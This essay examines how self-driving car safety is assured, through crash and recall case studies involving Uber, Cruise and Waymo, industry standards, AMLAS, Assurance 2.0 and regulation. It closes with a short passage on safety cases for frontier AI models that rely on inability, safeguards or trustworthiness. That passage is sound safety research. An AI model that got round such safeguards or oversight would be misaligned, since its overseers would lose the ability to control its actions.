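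The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for 1 second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The safety driver, an employee responsible for watching the road, was supposed to take over during the delay, but the software didn't alert her when it began. After the delay, the software calculated that it still couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had designed it to sound an alert and slow gently in such cases, rather than brake hard to lessen the impact.

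Besides the pause, the software limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared each second. When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. Braking immediately at a full 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22), or about 8 metres per second (29 km/h). With the limit, the car would have hit her at about 56 km/h even without the pause. Uber later quadrupled the limit, which gives about 38 km/h in the same calculation.

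### The backups Uber removed

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking system, much like the runtime monitors described earlier. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system works. But when Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, restaged the crash with a dummy on a closed course, a standard Volvo either avoided it or slowed down a lot.

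Only the safety driver was left to prevent the crash. Her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console, was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up with about 1 second left. NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond in time.

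The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and get worse as failures become rarer. This driver had completed the same route 73 times with the software in control. Uber had put two employees in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it cut the number to one so that it could run more cars. It had cameras facing the drivers and seldom reviewed the videos, but when it did, it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy in less than a year. The division that ran the tests had more than 1,000 employees but no dedicated safety manager.

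Uber also trained its safety drivers to expect people crossing between crosswalks, and the drivers told investigators that they had encountered them. The company therefore knew about a hazard that its software did not account for.

After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and added crossing mid-block to a pedestrian's possible goals. It removed the pause before braking, kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, returned to two employees per car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away. It also set up a safety department independent of the developers. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the woman. This confirms that the changes deal with this crash, but it is weak evidence about other unusual pedestrians,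 because the engineers knew exactly which case they had to pass.

### A bus with a hidden front

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco at about 16 km/h. Nobody was hurt. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint, and had just pulled out from a stop in front of the car.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) gives the sequence of events. The car first detected both sections of the bus. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front one. The bus slowed within a few seconds, but Cruise's software kept predicting that the hidden front section was moving forward and that the rear section would follow it. The car could detect the rear section slowing in front of it, but it acted on the prediction and braked too late.

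Software should keep track of objects it can no longer detect, since a pedestrian who walks behind a van is still there. Cruise's software wrongly gave its estimate of the hidden part of the bus more weight than its measurement of the visible part.

Cruise had introduced the fault in a release on 12 January. It updated all 300 affected cars within two days of the crash and then filed the recall. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* argues that such crashes are exceptionally rare, partly on the grounds that the company's cars had driven over 1 million driverless miles without another one. But only the miles driven since 12 January are relevant, because earlier releases didn't have the fault. Cruise also found in simulations that similar crashes were very unlikely, which is better evidence, provided that the simulated buses pull out and brake as real ones do.

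### Two cars and the same pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up behind, mispredicted the pickup's movement and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

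Waymo describes the way the pickup was being towed as exceptionally rare, and it probably is. But both Waymo cars had the same software, so the second was likely to make the same mistake as the first in the same situation, whereas a second human driver might well have judged it correctly. The usual crash-rate calculations leave out this kind of clustering.

Because the cars run the same software, one repair also works for all of them. Waymo had an update ready within nine days and recalled the software of 444 vehicles. The last of them received the update on 12 January, a month after the collisions.

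In this recall report, as in the one on the bus crash, the field for the cause of the defect is filled in as "not reported". Waymo describes the position of the pickup in detail but doesn't explain what its software predicted or why. An outside engineer can learn from the report which situation to test, but would have to run that test to find out whether a different company's predictor has the same weakness.

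### A pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed directly in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard and moved right but still hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her forward.

Cruise's cars had a subsystem that detected collisions and determined how the car responded. Depending on the location and severity of the collision and on who else was involved, the car would either stay where it was or pull over to avoid blocking traffic. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the subsystem misclassified the impact as a side collision and therefore directed the car to pull over. According to the report, this could happen when a person was lying low on the ground in the car's path.

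Pulling over is usually a better fallback than stopping in the lane, but here it caused harm. There is a strong reason for a car to stay still when it has just hit somebody and can't locate them, and a rule requiring this wouldn't depend on the car correctly identifying the direction of the impact. Cruise's remedy was a subsystem update that would have kept the car where it was. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) lists 950 affected systems and software dating back two years.

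Cruise met NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles the day after the crash and filed the required crash report, but its first written account to NHTSA left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. The chronology in Cruise's recall report lists the meetings but doesn't mention the omission, which is a good reason not to treat a company's recall report as an independent investigation.

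After reviewing past driving and running simulations for three weeks, Cruise estimated that this fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. The tenfold range shows how hard it is to estimate frequency from one case, even for the company that has all the data. The word "rare" is also unhelpful for large fleets. At the 3.9 million miles a week that Waymo's cars were driving in the spring of 2026, such a collision would happen roughly once every three weeks to once every six months.

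NHTSA was also investigating how Cruise's cars behaved near pedestrians in general. According to its closing file, it had two reports of crashes and two public reports of cars moving too close to people in crosswalks. In a separate investigation into sudden braking, NHTSA analysed 7,632 hard-braking events and in July 2024 asked Cruise for a recall, which the company filed in August, according to Smart Cities Dive. With thousands of events, investigators can look for patterns that they couldn't see in a single crash.

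### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel approached a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street on the bus's right. The car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, past the extended stop arm and close to children getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says that similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

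In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The software already had a feature that keeps cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. After the release, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and make the car drive on to get out of the way.

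The priority feature had caused no such behaviour before, and the new prediction method may well have been more accurate on average. The fault appeared only when the two worked together. An open-loop test of the predictor would probably miss it, because the error lies in what the planner does with the prediction. A closed-loop test could find it, but only if the simulation included a school bus that stayed stopped long enough and the scoring rule penalised leaving early.

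Waymo's monitoring recorded one of its cars slowing to 8 km/h for a school bus on 22 September and then continuing. In October, its engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause. Waymo installed an update between 5 and 17 November and decided on 2 December to file a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

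School districts counted more violations. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) reports that Austin's district had counted 19 between the start of the school year and 20 November, including one in which a student was still crossing the road after passing in front of the car. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) says that Atlanta's district had reported six since May. If any of those six happened before the August release, it must have had a different cause.

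These lists are unusually good because many buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles. If a Waymo car breaks another traffic rule, there may be no camera or person to record it. So the number of known school-bus violations can't show whether the cars are worse at handling school buses than at other tasks.

The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it had fixed the problem. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office asked the company whether it would comply. A district spokesman told CBS News that Waymo had refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). By pausing, Waymo would have lost more than eight hours of service a day, but the pause would have worked immediately and without relying on new software.

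### Did the update work?

Waymo's chief safety officer said that the update had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers". Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) contrasted this claim with five more incidents in November that the Austin district had reported to NHTSA. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* (2025), the district's lawyer complained that all five had happened after a 5 November letter from Waymo about software updates. But Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may have been running the old software.

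Later incidents are stronger evidence. On 1 December, two weeks after the last car received the update, Austin's count of violations rose to 20. By late January 2026 it was 23, and the NTSB had opened its own investigation, according to Education Week (2026). The district counted 19 violations in roughly the first three months of the school year and four in the next two months, which included the winter holidays. This suggests the update helped but didn't solve the whole problem.

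One of the January incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings. At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus stopped on the other side of the road with its lights flashing and stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

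Even if the November update worked exactly as Waymo described, the Austin car would still have passed the bus, because it had reached a safe state by itself and the human backup wrongly led it to proceed. The human backup also failed in Tempe, but by not acting when the software needed help. Developers could reduce the risk seen in Austin by letting a remote answer make a car more cautious but not clear it to proceed while its own sensors still suggest flashing lights. Some cars would then wait needlessly behind buses with faulty lights, but that is much less harmful than hitting a child.

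Five human drivers also passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. So even if Waymo's cars are better than human drivers, as the company claims, that could be a low standard. A competent driver stops every time, and the police don't excuse a driver for breaking this law less often than average.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles, which is an investigation into whether a recall fixed the defect. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. The agency also wants to find out what caused the later incidents.

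The update could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and nearly a year passed between the end of the update and the query. If there were 10 incidents a month before the update and 3 a month afterwards, there would be 20 in the first two months and 27 in the nine school months that followed, although the rate fell by 70 percent. To judge the update, NHTSA needs the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus, and only Waymo can supply the number of encounters.

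Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is encouraging because the period includes several months of school. But a citation requires a camera or a witness, and a police officer to follow up, so some incidents may have gone uncited. Waymo's wording also suggests that citations continued for up to four months after an update that was supposed to fix the problem.

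### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during school drop-off. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) reports that she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's later preliminary findings, according to which she got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a junction and crossed quickly between it and the one ahead. The Waymo car was travelling at 27 km/h and braked before it hit her.

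Waymo compared its car with the same model of an alert human driver that it had used for reconstructed fatal crashes, and concluded that such a driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. This supports the claim that the car reacted quickly. It doesn't settle whether the car should have been going that fast, because the modeled driver starts from the same speed and place as the car, whereas a careful person outside a school might already have slowed down.

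A car travelling at 27 km/h needs about 7 metres to stop, and one at 16 km/h needs about 3, under the same assumptions as for the parked van (a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared). If a child appears 5 metres ahead, the slower car stops in time but the faster one doesn't, even with a delay of only 0.3 seconds. NHTSA is investigating this choice of speed, including whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school and how Waymo intends its cars to behave in such places.

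NHTSA is also examining what happened after the impact. The car stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Unlike in Cruise's 2023 crash, a human decided when the car could move, and the child had already walked away.

### Recalls without a finished repair

Two more of Waymo's 2026 recalls concern cars that drove into places they should have avoided. In the first, cars could slow for standing water on a higher-speed road and then drive into it anyway, according to NHTSA (2026). In the second, cars could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed, according to an NHTSA notice. The notices don't identify the component that failed. In the first case, the slowing suggests that the car had detected something but made the wrong decision, which would point to planning more than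 to perception.

Waymo had no finished repair for either fault when it notified NHTSA, so it narrowed the operational design domain. It tightened its weather limits and updated its maps because of the flooding fault, and restricted freeway driving because of the construction-zone fault. According to Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an Albanian news report, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026. That claim needs confirmation from the department or Waymo.

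Restrictions like these reduce the company's business, but they do not change how its cars drive on the roads still open to them. A quick software update can introduce a new fault, as routine releases did in both the bus crash of March 2023 and the school-bus violations of 2025.

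## How the evidence is combined in standards and safety cases

After every software update, a developer has to decide again whether the car is safe enough to carry passengers. The evidence might include a better score on recorded driving, two new failures in simulation, a proof for the runtime monitor and three months of crash reports from the previous version. No formula combines these into one answer, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone isn't enough. Industry standards set out the work developers should do and record. In a safety case, the developer then argues from the results that the car is acceptably safe.

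### Which standard covers which harm

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes four of the five main standards. UL 4600 comes from an American safety organisation.

| Standard | Source of harm | What developers produce |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in hardware and software | Hazard ratings, safety requirements, tests of each software unit |
| ISO 21448 | Poor performance by a system that works as built | A search for dangerous conditions, evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable |
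| ISO/PAS 8800 | Both of these, in AI components | Records of the AI's requirements, data, training, testing and use, plus an argument |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Any part of a Level 3 or 4 driving system | One framework that joins the standards above |
| UL 4600 | Any part of the product | A safety case for the whole product |

Developers who follow ISO 26262 set integrity levels, write safety requirements for the software, and test its units separately and together, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). For a neural network, this process mostly shows that the chip and code run the network correctly.

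ISO 21448 covers the network's ordinary mistakes. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether developers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. Low sun that blinds the camera is known and unsafe, so developers can improve the detector or keep the car off the road at that hour. The unknown and unsafe area contains scenarios that nobody has thought of and that the car would handle badly. Developers use simulation and road tests to find these scenarios, then fix the car or restrict where it drives. They can measure how often new ones turn up, but not how many remain.

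A component that needs no integrity level under ISO 26262 can still be dangerous. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm, 2026) gives the example of a Level 2 car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable highways. If the perception network wrongly judges a road suitable, the driver may let go just when the car needs steering. The ISO 26262 analysis required no integrity level, because the driver remains responsible. But it rated the possible injuries as severe, so the developer still has to assess the remaining risk under ISO 21448.

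Developers can choose among several principles for judging that risk. The new system may have to be at least as safe as the old one, or its benefits may have to outweigh the risks it adds. A third principle requires developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and a fourth allows a technology to add only a little to the lowest natural death rate of any age group. A car that injures half as many people as human drivers do would meet the first two principles, but it would fail the third if the developer left out a cheap extra sensor that could prevent a tenth of the remaining injuries.

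ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600 cover the whole vehicle. Shinde and colleagues note that UL 4600 requires developers to support their arguments with evidence, including evidence about how the car's fallback performs, but doesn't prescribe a method.

### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), sets few detailed requirements, on the grounds that uses of AI in cars vary too much and the technology changes too fast. It gives principles for building a safety argument specific to each project. Hodge and colleagues see a gap in the document because it tells developers what they must achieve but not how to verify that they have achieved it. ISO already lists the document for revision.

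The British Standards Institution has published a worked example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), about a network that detects stop signs. Safety engineers start with the whole vehicle, deciding how many signs it may miss per 1,000 miles, and divide that by the number of signs it will pass in that distance. For example, if a car passes 500 signs per 1,000 miles and may miss one sign in 100,000 miles, it may miss one in every 50,000 signs.

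The camera captures each sign in many frames, so the requirement for a single frame can be much looser. In Hawkins' example, the detector must:

- detect stop signs on the car's path in 95 percent of frames when they are within 80 metres
- report a stop sign that isn't there in no more than about 1 percent of frames
- place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

As with pedestrians, scattered misses do little harm, because a car that travels at 20 metres per second and processes 20 frames a second has 80 frames in which to detect a sign. But a detector that misses one sign in 20 in all 80 frames and detects the rest in every frame also averages 95 percent, and it misses 2,500 times as many signs as the target of one in 50,000 allows. The limit on false detections would permit one every 5 seconds, so the planner has to wait for several detections before it brakes.

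Engineers next translate these requirements into terms that suit machine learning. The detector must reach a mean average precision of 0.90 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, damage and obstruction. This score combines missed signs, false detections and the accuracy of the box drawn around each sign. Because a gain in one part of the score can offset a loss in another, engineers must also show that 0.90 is high enough to meet all three original requirements.

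The data must also meet requirements: they must be relevant to the car's roads and camera, accurately labelled, balanced between types of sign and complete. The example uses about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign from German roads, for a car that will drive in Britain. Developers remove signs that Britain doesn't use, merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and generate extra images of heavy rain.

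Completeness is the hardest of the four to achieve. The listed weather, light and sign conditions have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. With 43 types of sign, there are 74,304 combinations, which is more than the number of images. Hawkins requires only the viable combinations, but many of those would still have very few images or only artificial ones.

Developers then train many candidate networks, starting from one that an autonomous truck used, and choose the candidate with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. To verify it, people who took no part in the training assemble a separate set of difficult images, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. The chosen network's score stays at 0.90 until artificial haze reaches a level of 0.5.

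Hawkins' stated aim is a detector that copes with fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The haze result doesn't show that the network meets this aim, because the example includes no measurements of human drivers and doesn't relate a haze level of 0.5 to an amount of real fog. If the network falls short, developers can add data or ask the vehicle's designers to keep the car out of dense fog. Hawkins goes through this process once, but a real project would repeat it many times. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers also have to plan how they will collect data from cars in use, reassess the argument and approve retrained networks.

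*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for language models in vehicles. It also asks what duties a company has when it can't inspect the model it uses.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

ISO/PAS 8800 requires an argument, and the AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) provides templates for one. Its developers at the University of York apply it to the same stop-sign detector in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). They draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of diagram that divides a claim into smaller claims until each one rests on a piece of evidence. Context and assumptions appear beside the claims they affect.

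1. **Scope.** Engineers describe the component, the car and its surroundings, and take the component's safety requirements from the hazard analysis of the whole car. The argument assumes that this analysis was right.
2. **Requirements.** They translate the safety requirements into measures of performance and robustness. Experts or simulations check that a network that meets these measures would make the car behave safely.
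3. **Data.** They create separate sets for development, internal testing and verification, and argue that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. **Learning.** Developers record each choice of network and training method with their reasons, and test the candidates on the internal data.
5. **Verification.** Other people test the chosen network on difficult data that its developers haven't used. They add mathematical proofs where the network is small enough.
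6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the network in the car, repeat the tests there and monitor it in use.

In the stop-sign example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that quantizes the network, so developers must repeat the stage 5 verification on the car's hardware.

Monitoring can also show that the original requirements were incomplete. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer that correctly identified cancers but marked too little of the affected tissue. The designers hadn't listed this hazard, so the team had to return to the hazard analysis behind stage 1.

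AMLAS mainly covers networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment. Paterson and colleagues say it needs further work for reinforcement learning, which some of the best planners use. The evidence is also expensive to produce, and engineers do most of the work by hand, according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), by Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues at the University of Warwick and the self-driving developer Wayve.

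### A small safety case for a motion predictor

The following safety case is a made-up example, much shorter than a real one. Its top claim is that errors by the motion predictor cause at most one injury collision per 10 million miles.

The context is a driverless taxi service in one city, on streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h and in weather without snow or dense fog. The predictor runs in 8-bit form on the car's computer, and a separate runtime monitor can override the planner. The case assumes that perception supplies correct positions, and another part of the full safety case would have to support that assumption. A "dangerous error" is a wrong prediction that would lead to a collision that injures someone if the monitor did nothing.

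| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **Data:** the recordings cover the road users and movements that the cars will meet | 2 million scenes from a full year in the city, counts for each type of road user, independent checks of the labels |
| **Performance:** dangerous errors occur at most once per 100,000 miles | Tests on later recordings for each type of road user, calibration checks, closed-loop tests of the 8-bit version |
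| **Monitor:** it prevents 99 percent of the resulting collisions | 100,000 simulated conflicts with deliberately wrong predictions, track tests with dummies, response times on the car's computer |
| **Field monitoring:** staff find new kinds of error early and act on them | Daily comparisons of predicted and actual paths, alarm limits, drills in which staff stop the fleet |

The second and third subclaims support the number in the top claim. If there is one dangerous error per 100,000 miles and the monitor fails in one out of 100 such cases, a collision occurs once per 10 million miles.

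Suppose a reviewer notices that the recordings contain no towed vehicles, which led to two Waymo crashes in 2023. The predictor might forecast that a pickup being towed backwards will travel in the direction it faces. The counts by type don't show the gap, because they include thousands of ordinary pickups. The performance tests don't either, because the test recordings also lack towed vehicles.

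The monitor may have the same weakness if it is also built on the assumption that vehicles move forwards. Suppose a taxi gets into a dangerous position near a towed vehicle once per million miles, and the predictor and the monitor both fail half the time, always together. This alone would cause a collision every 2 million miles, which is five times the rate allowed for all errors combined, so the top claim would fail.

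The developer could stage tows on a track, add them to the data and make the monitor use a vehicle's measured movement instead of the direction it faces. Until that work is finished, the taxis could keep well back from tow trucks. Other things may also be missing from the recordings, and field monitoring gives a rough indication of how much. If staff discover 20 new kinds of dangerous movement in the first million miles and only two in the fifth million, the next million will probably bring few more, though any one of them could be serious.

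### Writing the doubts into the case

Safety engineers have always looked for weaknesses in their arguments, but they often leave these doubts out of the written case. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 includes them in the case as "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. Developers must answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for the British defence ministry's research laboratory, distinguish rebutting from undercutting defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a log showing that the monitor failed to brake for a towed pickup. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim that may still be true. The lack of tests on towed vehicles undercuts the performance claim but does not rebut it, because the predictor might still handle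 them well.

Assurance 2.0 also limits an argument to five kinds of step, all of which occur in the predictor's case:

- **Concretion** makes a vague claim precise, as when "safe enough" becomes one collision per 10 million miles.
- **Decomposition** divides a claim into parts, such as data, performance and monitoring.
- **Substitution** replaces one claim with an equivalent one, for example when tests on a copy of the car's computer stand in for tests in the car.
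- **Calculation** derives a number, here by multiplying the two failure rates.
- **Evidence incorporation** connects a test result to the claim it supports.

Each step needs a side claim that justifies it. Multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the monitor's 1 percent failure rate also holds for the scenes where the predictor fails. The towed pickup defeats this side claim, although the multiplication is correct. Rushby makes a similar distinction in *assurance cases*, a page from SRI, the research institute where he works. Reviewers can check the reasoning by logic, but they have to judge separately how much they can learn about the system from the evidence.

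The aim of Assurance 2.0 is "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible new information would change the decision. That is a very high standard for a car on public streets, since every recall in the previous section began with new information that changed somebody's judgement about the software.

### Deciding on a release

Waymo has publicly described its approach to safety cases but hasn't published the complete case for its cars. The approach covers the vehicle's hardware, its driving behaviour and the daily operation of the fleet. Before a software release, reviewers compare the evidence with acceptance criteria and judge whether the remaining risk is reasonable. If it isn't, the company can fix the software, restrict where the cars drive or hold back the release.

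A safety case is useful because a better average can't cancel out a failed claim. Suppose a new predictor reduces the average error by 5 percent but makes cars drive on too early after stopping for a school bus. If the safety case includes a claim about school buses, that claim fails and reviewers have to deal with it before the release. If there is no such claim, they may approve the software because of the better average.

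Waymo says it evaluates each release, but its August 2025 release made cars drive past stopped school buses. Perhaps no test included a long enough wait, or one did and reviewers missed the problem. Outsiders can't tell which from the recall report, and the safety case isn't public.

### Criticisms and replies

The company that wants to release a system usually writes the system's safety case, and people who look for evidence that a system is safe tend to find some. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people responsible assumed an aircraft with such a long record was safe.

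Supporters of Assurance 2.0 reply that defeaters force developers to look for reasons they might be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues also invited outside experts to two workshops to find defeaters in their templates. This is an improvement, but a company can still decide which doubts to record. Chen and colleagues, who support the method, list confirmation bias among its unsolved problems. Reviewers who can demand the raw data and have no stake in the release date would help more than improving the diagram of the argument.

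Another criticism is that nobody knows how confident a finished case should make its readers. Suppose reviewers are 95 percent sure of each of the predictor's four subclaims. If the doubts are independent, they can be 0.95⁴, or 81 percent, sure that all four are true. With 100 such claims, the figure falls below 1 percent, although few engineers would consider the case worthless. The doubts also aren't independent, since the missing tows weaken several claims at once. Bloomfield and colleagues call calculating confidence a research topic, and say that in many situations engineers simply judge whether any significant doubts remain. A written judgement that others can challenge is better than an unexplained one, but it doesn't give a probability that the car is safe.

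Developers may also start to treat the document as the goal. Chen and colleagues note that engineers sometimes draw the diagrams after making the decisions. Their remedy is a set of spreadsheets that cover each phase of development under six headings, such as people, methods and environment, which makes it harder to forget a whole topic. But a team could fill in every row under "environment" without thinking of tow trucks, and the finished spreadsheet might make the case look more thorough than it is.

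Defenders of safety cases point out that UL 4600 avoids fixed checklists so that developers have to explain why their evidence is enough. The lack of a checklist also lets a company choose the evidence that suits it, so the result depends on how skilled and independent the reviewers are.

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) argue in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* that the assurance of autonomous AI systems does not yet match that of conventional safety-critical systems. They recommend causal models of the system and its environment, which let engineers make stronger statements about whether the requirements are complete. For example, a causal model of traffic might represent the force that moves a vehicle separately from the direction it faces. An engineer would then have reason to ask what happens when a vehicle moves in a direction it isn't facing, even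 if no recording shows this. Burton and colleagues accept that some uncertainty will remain because streets and driving systems are so complex, and they want safety cases to state it.

There is little direct evidence that safety cases reduce harm. Paterson and colleagues cite uses of AMLAS for emergency braking, wildfire alerts and sepsis treatment as evidence that engineers can apply the method. Their further case studies will examine whether the method is practical and produces a clear safety case. None of this shows that it reduces accidents. A fair test would be difficult, since companies that write careful safety cases probably take more care in other ways.

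The best argument for safety cases is that they could expose known kinds of mistakes. A safety case that linked each known hazard to a requirement and a test would probably have revealed that Uber's software didn't account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, though Uber might not have changed the software in response.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the rules differ mainly in who must be convinced before a driverless car carries passengers. The draft UN regulation on automated driving systems would require manufacturers to have a safety management system and a safety case, which authorities would check through audits and tests. The regulation isn't in force yet because countries can object until the end of January 2027. The United States and China don't belong to the agreement under which it would apply.

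In the European Union, a manufacturer needs type approval under the 2022 regulation. An approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety management and documentation and tests the vehicle, and the manufacturer must report on safety once the cars are in use. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes many driving components as high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. But most of the Act's duties don't apply directly to type-approved vehicles. The European Commission has to take those duties into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

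Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must get authorisation and take legal responsibility for how the car drives. The government aims to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, and before then companies can apply for permits to run passenger pilots.

China has run a national pilot programme since 2023, in which carmakers and fleet operators apply together and ministries approve particular models for particular areas. Cities such as Beijing and Shenzhen also have their own rules and permits.

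US federal rules don't require anyone outside a company to approve its driving software or accept its safety case before release. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal equipment standards, which don't test how well a vehicle drives. NHTSA acts mainly after release, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. States decide whether a company needs a permit. California requires one from its Department of Motor Vehicles and another from its utilities commission for paid rides.

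## Safety cases, operating limits and monitors for general AI

A developer of self-driving cars writes a safety case for a system that does one job on roads the developer has chosen. A company that releases a large language model knows much less about how people will use it. Researchers have nevertheless proposed safety cases, operating limits and monitors for general AI, and some companies have begun to use them.

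An invented example helps show how well these practices carry over. An online shop lets an agent, a language model that acts through software tools, handle refunds. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders, pays refunds and sends emails.

### Safety cases for frontier models

*Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) is one of the first detailed proposals for how to make a safety case for general AI. It describes four ways to argue that a model won't cause a catastrophe. The developer can argue that the model can't cause one, that safeguards would stop it from doing so, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe.

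The argument from inability is the easiest to test. A developer can give the model tasks that resemble parts of a cyberattack and, if it fails them, argue that it couldn't carry out a real one. Once a better model passes the tasks, the developer needs one of the other arguments, which depend on how the model or its safeguards behave in untested situations.

Buhl and colleagues argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. They don't count companies that build products on somebody else's model as frontier developers. In the example, however, the shop decides that the agent may pay refunds, and the model's developer may not know.

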